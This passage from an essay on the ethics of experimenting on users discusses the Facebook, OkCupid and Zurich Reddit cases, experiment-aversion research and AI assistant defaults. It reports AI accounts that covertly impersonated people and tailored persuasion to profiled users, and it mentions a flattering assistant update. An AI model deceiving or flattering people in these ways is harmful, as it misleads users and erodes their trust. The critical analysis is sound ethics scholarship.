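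Users couldn't refuse to take part except by staying off Facebook. The American Psychological Association expects psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Kramer and colleagues don't mention doing either.

The law professor James Grimmelmann also objected to the experiment's purpose. He argued that Facebook at least labels its advertisements, whereas this experiment tried to make people feel bad without their noticing. Kramer answered that the goal was never to upset anyone. The paper gives him some support, because other researchers had suggested that friends' happy posts make people feel lonely. If they were right, the group that saw fewer positive posts should have felt better, so it was unclear which group would be worse off. But Kramer and colleagues were testing for contagion, and if it was real, the experiment would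 make roughly 170,000 people feel slightly worse for a week.

### Why Cornell's board did not review the experiment

American universities have institutional review boards, committees that vet research on people. Cornell's board decided that this study didn't need its review. Facebook had already run the experiment and Jeffrey Hancock, the senior Cornell author, had access only to the results, so in the board's view he was not directly engaged in research on humans. Meyer points out that by the time the board made this decision, it was too late to protect the participants.

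The paper doesn't fit this account very well. It credits all three authors with designing the research, and Kramer alone with carrying it out and analyzing the data. Yet according to Cornell's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Hancock and Jamie Guillory analyzed the results of research that Facebook had already conducted. There may be an innocent explanation, since academics use "designed" loosely and Kramer said he had designed the experiment himself. But if the Cornell researchers helped plan it, the board should have seen it before it began. Otherwise, any academic could avoid review by finding a company to run the experiment.

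The psychologist Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, had been concerned until the authors told her their local board had approved it. When the outcry began, she said she was "a little creeped out, too."

In July 2014 the journal published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. In it, Verma (2014), the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, the American federal policy on human research, but Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to.

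Verma defended the decision to publish the paper and did not retract it or question its results. He also did not accuse Facebook or Cornell of breaking any rule, or discuss whether the experiment had hurt anyone. An accompanying correction clarified that Guillory had been Hancock's graduate student at Cornell during the experiment.

### The feed was already affecting people

Fiske first understood that the board had approved the study because Facebook "apparently manipulates people's News Feeds all the time." The board's actual reason was different, but this is still a serious defense of the experiment. According to Meyer, Facebook said in 2013 that it was choosing from an average of 1,500 possible items for a user's feed at any one time. Any way of choosing probably has some effect on mood. That year the company changed the feed to show more news stories, and sites like BuzzFeed and Upworthy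 got record traffic. If the change also made people more anxious, Facebook may never have found out, whereas the researchers in the 2012 experiment at least tried to measure the effect on mood.

The results also suggest how a company could influence moods without meaning to. People wrote 3.3 percent less when Facebook withheld positive posts, so a company that wanted them to write more would have a commercial reason to show them positive posts.

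This defense works against people who accept the ordinary feed and object only to the risk of the test. It doesn't show that the ordinary feed is acceptable or address Grimmelmann's complaint about purpose. A manager who rearranges the desks may upset some of her staff by accident. If she rearranges them to find out who gets upset, her staff have a further complaint, even if the desks end up in the same places.

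Researchers could have learned part of the answer without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014), which Kramer co-authored, found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed Twitter users for a week and altered nothing, citing the ethical problems of manipulating content on a massive scale. Such studies can provide evidence that emotions spread, but Facebook would learn more about the effects of a new ranking rule by trying it on some people and not others.

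### OkCupid's false match scores

About a month after the outcry began, Christian Rudder of the dating site OkCupid described several of the site's own experiments in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014). OkCupid had once removed every photo for seven hours. It had also hidden the text of some profiles to see whether this changed users' ratings, and found that it hardly did.

Another experiment tested whether OkCupid's compatibility scores worked only because people believed them. The site told pairs whom its formula rated a 30 percent match that they were a 90 percent match. These pairs sent more first messages and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. OkCupid also told some good matches that they were bad.

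Rudder argued that most ideas are bad and websites find this out by experimenting, so anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any time. That is a reasonable defense of hiding photos or text. But Fortune (2014) objected that by showing false scores, OkCupid had lied to users about the very thing it had promised them. Facebook withheld posts but didn't give people false information about their friends.

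After its experiment, OkCupid told the users involved their correct match percentages. Facebook apparently did nothing similar. Someone about to go on a third date with a 30 percent match could then reconsider, although she had already spent two evenings on the match. The company could also have asked for volunteers willing to have some of their scores falsified for a month, which many people would probably have found fun.

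### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A second model guessed people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history to tailor the arguments to them. According to The Decoder, the researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

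Unlike Facebook, the Reddit researchers consulted an ethics committee first. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

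After the study became public, the University of Zurich said it wasn't responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. But the researchers had cited the university's approval when they told the moderators what they had done. Cornell and Zurich both had ethics committees, and each university later explained why the experiment had not really been its own.

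The researchers argued that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), accepts that researchers can sometimes proceed without consent if the risk is low and no other method would work. But she would have required the moderators' permission, and she thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

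AI persuasion could also be studied in other ways. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) studied hidden persuasion on a custom-built chatbot, without posting on a forum under a false name. Some of the 3,160 participants got a version that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

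Kalla's result is also somewhat reassuring about hidden slants in ordinary assistants. But it covers only one kind of subject, and people may resist advice about tax more or less than advice about their families.

The Zurich team's AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing views, according to Horizons. But Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* points out that the researchers did not control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts. This makes it harder to argue that the findings justified the deception.

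The consequences were more severe than after the Facebook study. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, although it considered the risks minimal and at first thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit removed the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands" (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologized in early May 2025, abandoned publication, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. The 2026 paper *How Far Did They Go?* examines the AI accounts' persuasive tactics.

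Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. That seems too strong compared with medical experiments in which people died. But Sara Gilbert of Cornell raised a harm that the university left out when it described the risk as minimal. If people on the forum can no longer trust that they are arguing with a person, the forum may stop working, even for members who never read the AI's comments.

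### Why a week-long test caused more anger than permanent changes

The Facebook study does very well by most of the five limits on a bounded experiment. It involved fewer than one in a thousand of Facebook's more than 800 million users, and about half of those participants were controls. It lasted a week, after which the feeds returned to normal. The withheld posts were available on friends' pages throughout, but participants didn't know that anything was missing, so they had no reason to go looking for, say, a friend's engagement announcement.

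The study did not meet the remaining limit, on how far effects spread. If emotions are contagious, participants who wrote gloomier posts would have passed some of the gloom on to friends outside the experiment. Kramer and colleagues measured only the effect on participants. The effect on their friends was presumably even smaller, but the researchers had designed the experiment around a process they could not contain.

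A permanent change to everyone's feed has none of the first three limits, and Facebook made such changes with much less protest. One reason is that people could read in the paper, in unusually frank terms, that Facebook had transferred emotions to people "without their awareness". A company that changes a ranking rule for everyone usually publishes nothing like that, and without a control group it may not know how the change affected people. The comparison with a control group made this study informative, and it also gave people evidence that Facebook had affected them.

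The Zurich experiment took place on a single forum and drew a reaction at least as harsh, so the number of people involved doesn't explain the anger. People seem to have minded more that someone had set out to manipulate them in a place where they had gone to see friends or argue. Some may also dislike randomized comparisons themselves, even when they would accept giving either version to everyone.

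The complaint about deliberate manipulation is fair, and a company could deceive the people in an experiment while observing all five limits. The complaint about secrecy is fair too, but it applies at least as strongly to unannounced permanent changes, which affect more people for longer. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said in response to the Zurich case that people deserve to know when scientists or companies have systematically influenced their lives. Mary Gray, in *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology), extends the criticism of the Facebook study to AI products, whose users have often been subjects of social experiments without agreeing to it.

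If companies get into trouble only for the experiments they publish, they have a good reason to publish fewer. The bioethicist Eric Meslin warned in Relias Media's *Special Report* that punishing Facebook could drive such research underground. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, some people believe this happened, although the controversy may also have led Facebook to create an ethical review process.

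## Whether untested universal release is worse than a randomized comparison

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argues that people are wrong to be more suspicious of a company that randomizes users between two versions than of one that gives everybody an untested version. She calls this mistake the A/B illusion. For example, if Facebook had hidden some cheerful posts from every user in 2012 and never measured the result, probably few people would have complained.

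### Meyer's argument

Businesses, lawmakers and doctors introduce new practices all the time. Drug companies must first try a new drug on small groups, but Meyer points out that no regulator demands such evidence for most other changes, or feasibly could. She thinks responsible innovators should therefore keep testing what they do, and that they are sometimes morally obliged to. Her argument goes roughly like this:

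1. Giving everyone A would be acceptable.
2. Giving everyone B would be acceptable.
3. Nobody knows whether A or B is better.
4. In a randomized comparison everyone gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that it would have been wrong to give them anyway.
5. The comparison can show which is better, and giving everyone the same version usually can't.
6. So the comparison wrongs nobody, and it is better than giving everyone A or B untested.

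Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, illustrate this with the publisher Pearson Education. Pearson gave students at different schools one of three versions of its math and computer science software. Two versions displayed encouraging messages and the third displayed none. Critics condemned the trial, although apparently nobody had objected to the earlier software, which had no messages, and few people would have minded if Pearson had added messages for everyone. The students without messages attempted more problems, so Pearson might have given every school a worse version if it had followed its instincts. (Attempting more problems isn't the same as learning more, so the trial may not have settled which version was worse.)

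The students hadn't agreed to take part, but a universal change would also have been made without their agreement, so lack of consent alone can't make a test worse than a universal release. This is a strong point, and the fourth premise depends on it. But that premise covers only what people receive, not the complaint that an experimenter set out to use people for study, which was part of the objection to Facebook's experiment.

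A case from Norway supports the fifth premise. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* (Gopinathan, Elgersma and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of extra teachers in primary schools. In 2018, before the trial had produced results, the government introduced a national rule on how many teachers schools needed. The researchers had planned to follow pupils through the first four grades, but had to limit their conclusions to the first two because the rule disturbed the comparison.

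### Whether people dislike experiments or what is in them

Meyer and colleagues looked for the A/B illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a single decision and rated how appropriate it was on a scale from 1 to 5. In one story, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges got an average rating of 3.93, and putting them on posters got 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other got 2.74.

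The researchers found the same pattern when a doctor chose between two blood pressure drugs, known only as A and B, so participants had no reason to prefer either. The effect was about 30 percent smaller when the story took place in a walk-in clinic where each patient's drug already depended on which doctor was free. Healthcare workers reacted much as other people did. There was no clear effect for a story about basic income.

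In the four studies where the researchers sorted participants' comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a universal policy did, although none of the stories mentioned consent. Participants also commonly objected that the experimenter was treating people like guinea pigs. Some thought experts already knew, or should know, what worked.

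This looks like experiment aversion, the tendency to object to a randomized comparison of two policies while accepting either policy for everyone. But each participant had rated only one option, and Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) showed in *Experimentation Aversion* how such ratings can mislead. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts. If a host serves everyone a dairy dessert, 30 percent will object, and likewise for a peanut dessert. If he assigns the desserts at random, 60 percent will object, even though none of them minds experiments.

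Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared the experiment with whichever policy a person liked less. Nobody in the original studies had rated both policies, so the researchers estimated the rating of the less-liked policy by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies, so the aversion disappeared.

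They attributed the effect in the remaining two scenarios to the stories themselves. A director who has thought of both badges and posters, but gives each patient the benefit of only one, may seem to be risking lives to save printing costs. In their view, people object to something in the experiment, as OkCupid's critics objected to the lying, or to something its description reveals.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, responded by having each of 1,955 people rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment lower than whichever policy they liked less. About 24 percent called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. However, people seem more divided over experiments than opposed to them, since 37 percent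 ranked the experiment best of the three options and 44 percent ranked it worst. In the walk-in clinic scenario, 59 percent ranked it best even though it had the lowest average rating.

The dispute resumed in 2023, when Mažar reported seven studies with 5,200 participants in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. She ran the studies with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact repeat of an earlier study found experiment aversion. The other six varied factors such as wording, country and recruitment method, and found no general pattern.

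Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact repeat had worked perfectly, and that the other studies had changed too much at once for anyone to tell which change mattered. For instance, those studies asked six questions about each hospital instead of one, and participants may have stopped paying attention. Bas and colleagues are right that the original finding can be repeated. But if the effect can disappear when researchers present the scenario differently, it is a poor guide to how a billion people would react to a test of their assistant.

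Later evidence suggests that people object more to an experiment when they think somebody already knows the answer. Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, surveyed laypeople and clinicians during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated the experiment below both policies it compared, and 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. Aversion was lowest for trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people could see that the disease was new. If so, a company might meet less resistance by admitting that it didn't know how a new default would affect people.

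### What people approve of and what they choose

People may also choose an experiment that they hesitate to call moral. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German program that helps low-income households replace inefficient refrigerators. Participants compared sending households a letter about what they would lose by not taking part, putting a reminder inside the refrigerator, and assigning households to one or the other at random. In one group, 39 percent called random assignment the most moral option. In another, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose it. So did 67 percent of 75 policy-makers and welfare practitioners.

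Participants in the real vote could later earn money by predicting the results accurately, which gave some of them a selfish reason to want data. But *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2025) also found strong support for policy experiments among Dutch voters, especially those without a strong opinion about the policy itself.

These percentages can't show whether an experiment is right or wrong. Most people might dislike a fair test, and a household could have a good complaint about a test that 72 percent of strangers chose for it. Public attitudes matter mainly because they affect what companies do. Meyer and colleagues worry that decision-makers who expect an outcry will skip the test or run it in secret.

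### How many people a test exposes

Suppose an assistant has 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, and its developer has a new default that will harm people in a way nobody has foreseen. One person using the new version for one week is one person-week of exposure.

If the company releases the change to all 500 million users and withdraws it after three days, the exposure is 500 million × 3/7, or about 214 million person-weeks. A two-week test on one percent of users exposes 5 million people, for a total of 10 million person-weeks. If the test misses the harm, the company releases the change to everyone and again takes three days to catch it.

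| What happens | Expected exposure, in person-weeks |
|---|---|
| Universal release with no test | 214 million |
| Test that always catches the harm | 10 million |
| Test that catches it four times in five | 53 million |
| Test that measures the wrong outcome and catches nothing | 224 million |

The third figure is the 10 million from the test plus a one-in-five chance of another 214 million. More generally, if p is the chance that the test catches the harm, the expected exposure is

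10 + (1 − p) × 214 million person-weeks.

This is lower than 214 million whenever p is more than about 0.047. On these assumptions, even a bad test is worth running if it catches the harm more than about one time in 21.

The assumptions favor testing, though. Passing a test may, for example, make staff slower to believe complaints. If that delays withdrawal by one day, a problem the test misses will cause 286 million person-weeks of harm after the test, and the test must then catch the problem about 29 percent of the time to be worth running.

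The example also assumes that the company would have released the change anyway. If staff have doubts and a good test result persuades them to go ahead, the test causes all 224 million person-weeks in the last row. Something like this happened with OpenAI's flattering update in April 2025.

Testing also delays good changes. If the new default is an improvement, a two-week test withholds it from 495 million people, or 990 million person-weeks in total. If it is harmful, the test that works four times in five prevents about 161 million person-weeks of exposure. If good and bad changes are equally likely, testing is worthwhile only when a week of the bad change does more than about six times as much harm as a week of the good one does good. That could easily be true of moral defaults, since a slightly more tactful assistant makes little difference to most people, while bad advice can cost someone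 their savings. It is less obvious for a change that might stop the assistant from encouraging self-harm.

The numbers change a great deal for slow harms. A harm that took a year to notice would affect users for 26 billion person-weeks after a universal release, so even a one percent chance of catching it early would save, on average, far more than the 10 million person-weeks lost to the test. But a two-week test may have almost no chance of catching such a harm. The count also leaves out people who don't use the assistant.

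### When neither version is acceptable

Meyer's first two premises require each version to be acceptable for everyone, and a company can't make a bad version acceptable by assigning it at random. Suppose version A tells the man with the redundancy pay that his café plan is inspiring, and version B also urges him to sign the lease today. A randomized comparison might show which version leads more people to lose their savings, but the company shouldn't give either version to anyone.

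A company that compares a new version only with the current one could easily be comparing two flattering versions. GPT-4o, for example, was already flattering before the April update. Somebody has to judge each version separately before the comparison starts. Dietvorst and colleagues' advice is most useful here, since they suggest that organizations can make experiments acceptable by leaving out objectionable policies.

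### What it takes for nobody to know which is better

Research ethicists call the uncertainty in Meyer's third premise equipoise. In *Policy Equipoise and Interventional Superiority*, MacKay writes that the usual rule for policy trials permits random assignment when the relevant experts are meaningfully uncertain about which option is superior. The Transfer Project's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* explains why this seems fair. If informed people reasonably disagree about which option is best, then before the results are known, nobody is worse off for being assigned to one group rather than the other.

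Experts don't have to be evenly split before a company tests a new default, and a company that waited for that would test almost nothing. But if nearly all specialists in self-harm think the default is dangerous, the company can't claim the question is uncertain just because its product managers are hopeful.

MacKay also asks what "superior" means when an option is likely to do better on one outcome but its effects on other outcomes are unknown. An assistant that suggests apologizing first might shorten quarrels but leave some people apologizing to partners who mistreat them. Experts could agree about both effects and still disagree about which version of the assistant is better because they weigh the effects differently, and a test of any size couldn't settle that disagreement.

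For reasons like these, some writers doubt that the medical idea carries over at all. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine as analogous* argues that policy has no equivalent of clinical equipoise. This goes too far for some value changes. If a company wants to know which of two replies leads more suicidal users to call a helpline, nearly everyone agrees on which result would be better, and experts may be unsure which reply will achieve it.

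Even when experts are uncertain which option is better, an individual may have good reason to prefer one. Meyer and colleagues mention the trial that compared removing a whole breast with removing only the tumor. Even if the two operations were equally effective, a woman could reasonably care which one she had. Similarly, a user who has asked friends for years to be blunt with her may be worse off with a gentler assistant, even if the average user isn't.

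Random assignment can be fair even when one option is clearly better. MacKay and Cohn (2023), in *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise*, discuss the argument that a lottery is a fair way to allocate something scarce. The evaluation organization 3ie gives the example of a high-risk group with too few vaccines for all its members. A lottery within the group is fair because its members have equally strong claims to a dose, and stronger claims than anyone outside the group.

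Scarcity rarely gives an AI company a reason to randomize, because the company can usually give a safer default to every user within a day or so. A model too expensive to run for everyone would be an exception. Otherwise, if staff already have good reason to think that one version protects people better, they can't justify withholding it from half their users by citing scarcity.

### Giving people different moral advice at random

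Randomization helps researchers learn, but MacKay (2020) points out in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* that it also decides who gets which benefits. Some people may object to assigning benefits this way even when nobody knows which version is better.

Norwegian agencies told Gopinathan and colleagues that trials can conflict with legal rules on equal treatment. For example, researchers can't give a control group smaller welfare benefits than the law provides. In a trial of small-group math teaching, parents worried that children who didn't get the extra teaching would lose motivation. A private company has more freedom to treat some customers differently from others than public bodies dealing with children and legal rights do. But people may still feel that moral advice shouldn't be assigned at random.

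Suppose two sisters separately ask an assistant whether one of them should give up her job to look after their father. One is in the test group, and the assistant stresses what she owes him. The other is in the control group, and it stresses what she would be giving up. Each answer might be reasonable alone, but together they could start a quarrel that neither sister would understand, since neither knows about the test.

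Meyer could reply that chance already plays a part, as it does in the walk-in clinic. Even after a universal release, an assistant may give different advice to two people who ask the same question on different days. This reply seems good when the test is short and both versions are decent. It is much weaker when one group gets less protection, such as fewer warnings about a dangerous drug combination.

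A company could adopt a version of the Norwegian rule and give everyone in a test at least as much protection as the current model provides. But it could then never find out whether the current model warns people so often that they ignore the warnings. It could study that with volunteers who knew what it was testing, although volunteers may respond differently from everyone else.

### What the comparison teaches

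A comparison shows only which version does better on whatever the company measures, whereas the fifth premise is that it can show which version is better. Online testing developed largely to attract and hold attention. According to Stanford's Graduate School of Business, the engineers behind Microsoft's search engine Bing were running thousands of A/B tests a year by 2008, and these tests focused on short-term effects on users.

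If a randomized comparison shows that a flattering assistant gets more daily visits, managers can cite that result against the doubts of staff who talked to the model. Those doubts would have had more chance to influence an untested decision. A comparison that measures only engagement can therefore be worse than no comparison. Meyer's argument doesn't allow for this unless "better" in the third and fifth premises means better for the people affected.

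### Leaving the model unchanged

Meyer's argument compares running a test with giving everyone A or B, but a company that is unsure about a new default can often keep the old one and test nothing. Dietvorst and colleagues note that the typical A/B test compares a new policy with the existing one. In the invented example, keeping the old default would expose nobody to the harmful change, while even a perfect test would involve 10 million person-weeks of exposure.

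A company can't justify a randomized test of a change just by showing that the test is better than releasing the change to everyone untested. It also needs some reason to think the change might be worth making. If the only reason is that a warmer assistant might bring people back more often, leaving the model unchanged is probably better for users.

Meyer and colleagues argue against treating the existing policy as a safe baseline, because the world outside an experiment is often just "the A condition of an A/B test that was never conducted". Many moral defaults are untested in this way. But a billion people have been using the current assistant, so the company has probably heard about its most obvious faults. It knows less about a version that nobody outside the company has used.

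Chlond and colleagues gave voters the option of keeping the program's existing letter, and 72 percent still chose the experiment. Their choice seems sensible when the worst likely result is that a reminder in a refrigerator doesn't work, but it doesn't follow that people should accept a test of how an assistant talks to someone who is thinking of leaving her husband.

Keeping the old version can also be the worst choice. If an assistant is encouraging some users to hurt themselves, testing a correction on one percent of users for two weeks would leave the other 99 percent with the dangerous version. OpenAI was right not to test its April 2025 rollback this way. People had already used the restored version for about a month, and any delay would have left more people with a version that OpenAI knew was doing harm.

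## What research ethics requires of experiments on people

A university psychologist testing whether advice to apologize first helps couples would normally need the couples' consent and a committee's permission, but an AI company can give the same advice to a billion people without either. The psychologist's duties come from a few codes, several of which were written because researchers had abused their subjects.

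### The research codes

American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors of experimenting on prisoners. Its first article requires the subject's voluntary consent. Under the other nine, an experiment must promise useful results that researchers can't get any other way, and it must avoid unnecessary suffering. The subject may leave at any time, and the scientist must stop if continuing looks dangerous.

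The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has revised it several times. Under the 2013 version, which van de Poel went through article by article, medical researchers should write a protocol, have an ethics committee review it, enter the study in a public register and publish the results. They should also compare a new treatment with the best proven one, and put the subjects' interests ahead of gaining knowledge.

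In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left black men's syphilis untreated for decades. After public outrage over the study, a US federal commission wrote the Belmont Report of 1979, which sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding needless harm and making sure the likely benefits outweigh the risks. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

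The Common Rule puts much of this into American regulations. A review board may approve a study only if the researchers keep risks low and reasonable for the expected benefit, choose subjects fairly, and obtain and record consent. They must also protect privacy and vulnerable people. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable.

Van de Poel noticed that the Nuremberg Code has no article specifically about justice, probably because it was written in response to Nazi atrocities and nobody has revised it since. The later codes added justice. Research ethics has changed as people found out what the earlier rules missed, which is roughly how Dewey thought moral principles should develop.

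### Why a product change usually isn't research

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Suppose a company gives the apologizing version of its assistant to one percent of users for two weeks, only to decide whether to release it. The test is systematic, but its purpose is to improve a product. If the company's scientists designed the same test to learn about apologies and marriage in general, it would count as research, even though the couples would go through the same thing. If the company switched everyone to the new version and measured nothing, it wouldn't be investigating anything.

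The rule also applies mainly to research that federal agencies carry out or fund, so Facebook didn't have to follow it in 2012. Who pays for a test and why they run it have little to do with how badly it could hurt someone. A narrow definition of research is sensible because a broad one could require review boards to approve restaurant menus and bus timetables. But a narrow one gives people more protection when someone is trying to learn from what happens to them than when no one is.

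In 2007, American regulators objected to a project in which Michigan hospitals used a checklist to prevent infections, because researchers were studying the results without full ethics review. Oddly, any of those hospitals could have adopted the same checklist for every patient without an ethics board's approval. The regulators relented in early 2008.

The gap can also weaken the rules that do exist. Mollen points out that a company may collect data without the consent academics would have needed, and that academics can use the data once it is public. The Cornell board's reasoning about the Facebook study was similar. Mollen also warns that companies may run tests in regions with little oversight, or on people who know least about the risks.

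In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor argues that authorities should update the definition of experimentation because they can no longer assume that an experiment affects only one visible group of people. She also objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the ones being experimented on. She is right that experiments can affect people outside a visible group. A husband who receives an apology that an AI assistant suggested to his wife, for example, does not know he is part of an experiment. A wider definition would still have to exclude trivial changes.

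Even a company that followed the American principles strictly might miss such effects. Mary Gray argues in Issues in Science and Technology that the Belmont principles are too individualistic for AI, since they mostly concern a researcher's dealings with each participant. The Common Rule is similarly limited, because under it boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board reviewing the one-percent test would therefore consider the couples in it, but arguably not the billion people who would get the new default if the test went well.

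### Sixteen conditions for an experimental technology

The medical codes don't fit technologies whose risks may be unknown and may fall on whole groups, so Van de Poel wrote his conditions for these cases. He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and part of the Common Rule under four principles, then rewrote them to fit.

The table applies his conditions to a hypothetical release in which a company switches all 1.2 billion weekly users to the apologizing version in one day. The company has run safety tests and a two-week A/B test, in which users reported fewer quarrels. It has kept the old model, said what would make it switch back, and posted a short notice on its website.

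| Aim | Condition | Does the release satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | It could, after longer trials with volunteers |
| | 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with care for privacy | It could, by surveying couples who agree to it |
| | 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Yes |
| | 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Only partly, while everyone gets the change |
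| | 5. Deliberate scaling up | No |
| | 6. Flexibility, and no lock-in | It could, if the old version stays in use |
| | 7. No damage to resilience | Doubtful |
| Doing good | 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Yes |
| | 9. Clear responsibilities for running, watching and stopping it | It could |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Subjects know about it | It could for users, but not for everyone else |
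| | 11. Approval by democratically legitimized bodies | No, and no such body covers all the users |
| | 12. Subjects can influence how it runs | It could, through panels of users |
| | 13. Subjects can withdraw | It could for users, but not for everyone else |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or gain particularly | Not reliably |
| | 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | It could, if the company finds out who loses |
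| | 16. Harm is reversible, or people get compensation | Not for everyone |

The fifth condition requires the company to scale up gradually, which it can't do if it switches everyone over on the same day. Releasing the change in stages would satisfy the condition and make risks easier to contain.

The seventh condition comes from Wildavsky's idea that people need to be able to cope with surprises. If every couple gets the same advice and it turns out to be bad, they will have fewer friends with different habits to compare it with. But people also learn how to quarrel from parents, films and rival assistants, so it's hard to say how much one default would reduce their resilience.

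Justice is the hardest requirement to meet at this scale. The company can train the model not to suggest an apology when someone mentions violence, but a woman whose partner hits her may write only that they "had a fight about dinner". Even if this were very rare, thousands of people could get advice that might keep them in danger. Mollen points out more generally that researchers can't easily protect vulnerable people whom they can't identify. Compensation would fail for a similar reason. If she stayed with him another year, nobody could trace her decision to one reply.

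Some conditions are easier to meet for an AI company than for most of the developers van de Poel had in mind. He included the ninth condition because a new technology often has no single experimenter, so it may be unclear who should watch for harm and who can stop it. One company controls the assistant and could name the people responsible.

Van de Poel says his list isn't a checklist, so adding up the passes and failures would be a mistake. He treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override. If the old version were urging beaten wives to apologize and the new one stopped, the company should switch everyone immediately and ignore the fifth condition. The company has no such urgent reason to release the apologizing version, so it has no good excuse for skipping the stages.

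The eighth condition is weaker than its medical counterpart. Medical codes require researchers to weigh benefits against risks, whereas van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, because people often know too little about a new technology to weigh them. His reason is fair, but nearly any company can honestly expect some benefit from its own product. The condition would stop very few releases, so most of the protection has to come from the other conditions.

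### Approval in place of individual consent

Van de Poel gives several reasons for replacing Martin and Schinzinger's test of informed consent:

1. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a technology could affect, let alone ask them all.
2. If everyone's consent were necessary, any one person could block a technology however much it would benefit others. The risks of a new sunscreen fall mostly on the people who use it, but a nuclear meltdown would harm people who had refused the power station.
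3. The information that a rational person would need may not exist yet.
4. Even in medicine, some ethicists argue that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an experiment acceptable.

Martin and Schinzinger had tried to solve the first problem by letting a representative group consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, each member would have a veto again. If a majority is enough, he doubts that this is still informed consent.

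He therefore keeps the duty to inform people and adds approval by a democratically legitimized body. A majority might still sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit, so subjects must also have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. The justice conditions further protect subjects.

His reasons are weaker for an assistant's users than for a power station's neighbors. The company can put a question on each user's screen, and one person's refusal needn't block anyone else, since the company can run two versions of the model. Unknown effects don't rule out consent either. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree to risks that nobody fully understands, and what matters is that the researchers say so. (Accepting a company's terms of service may not come close to this.)

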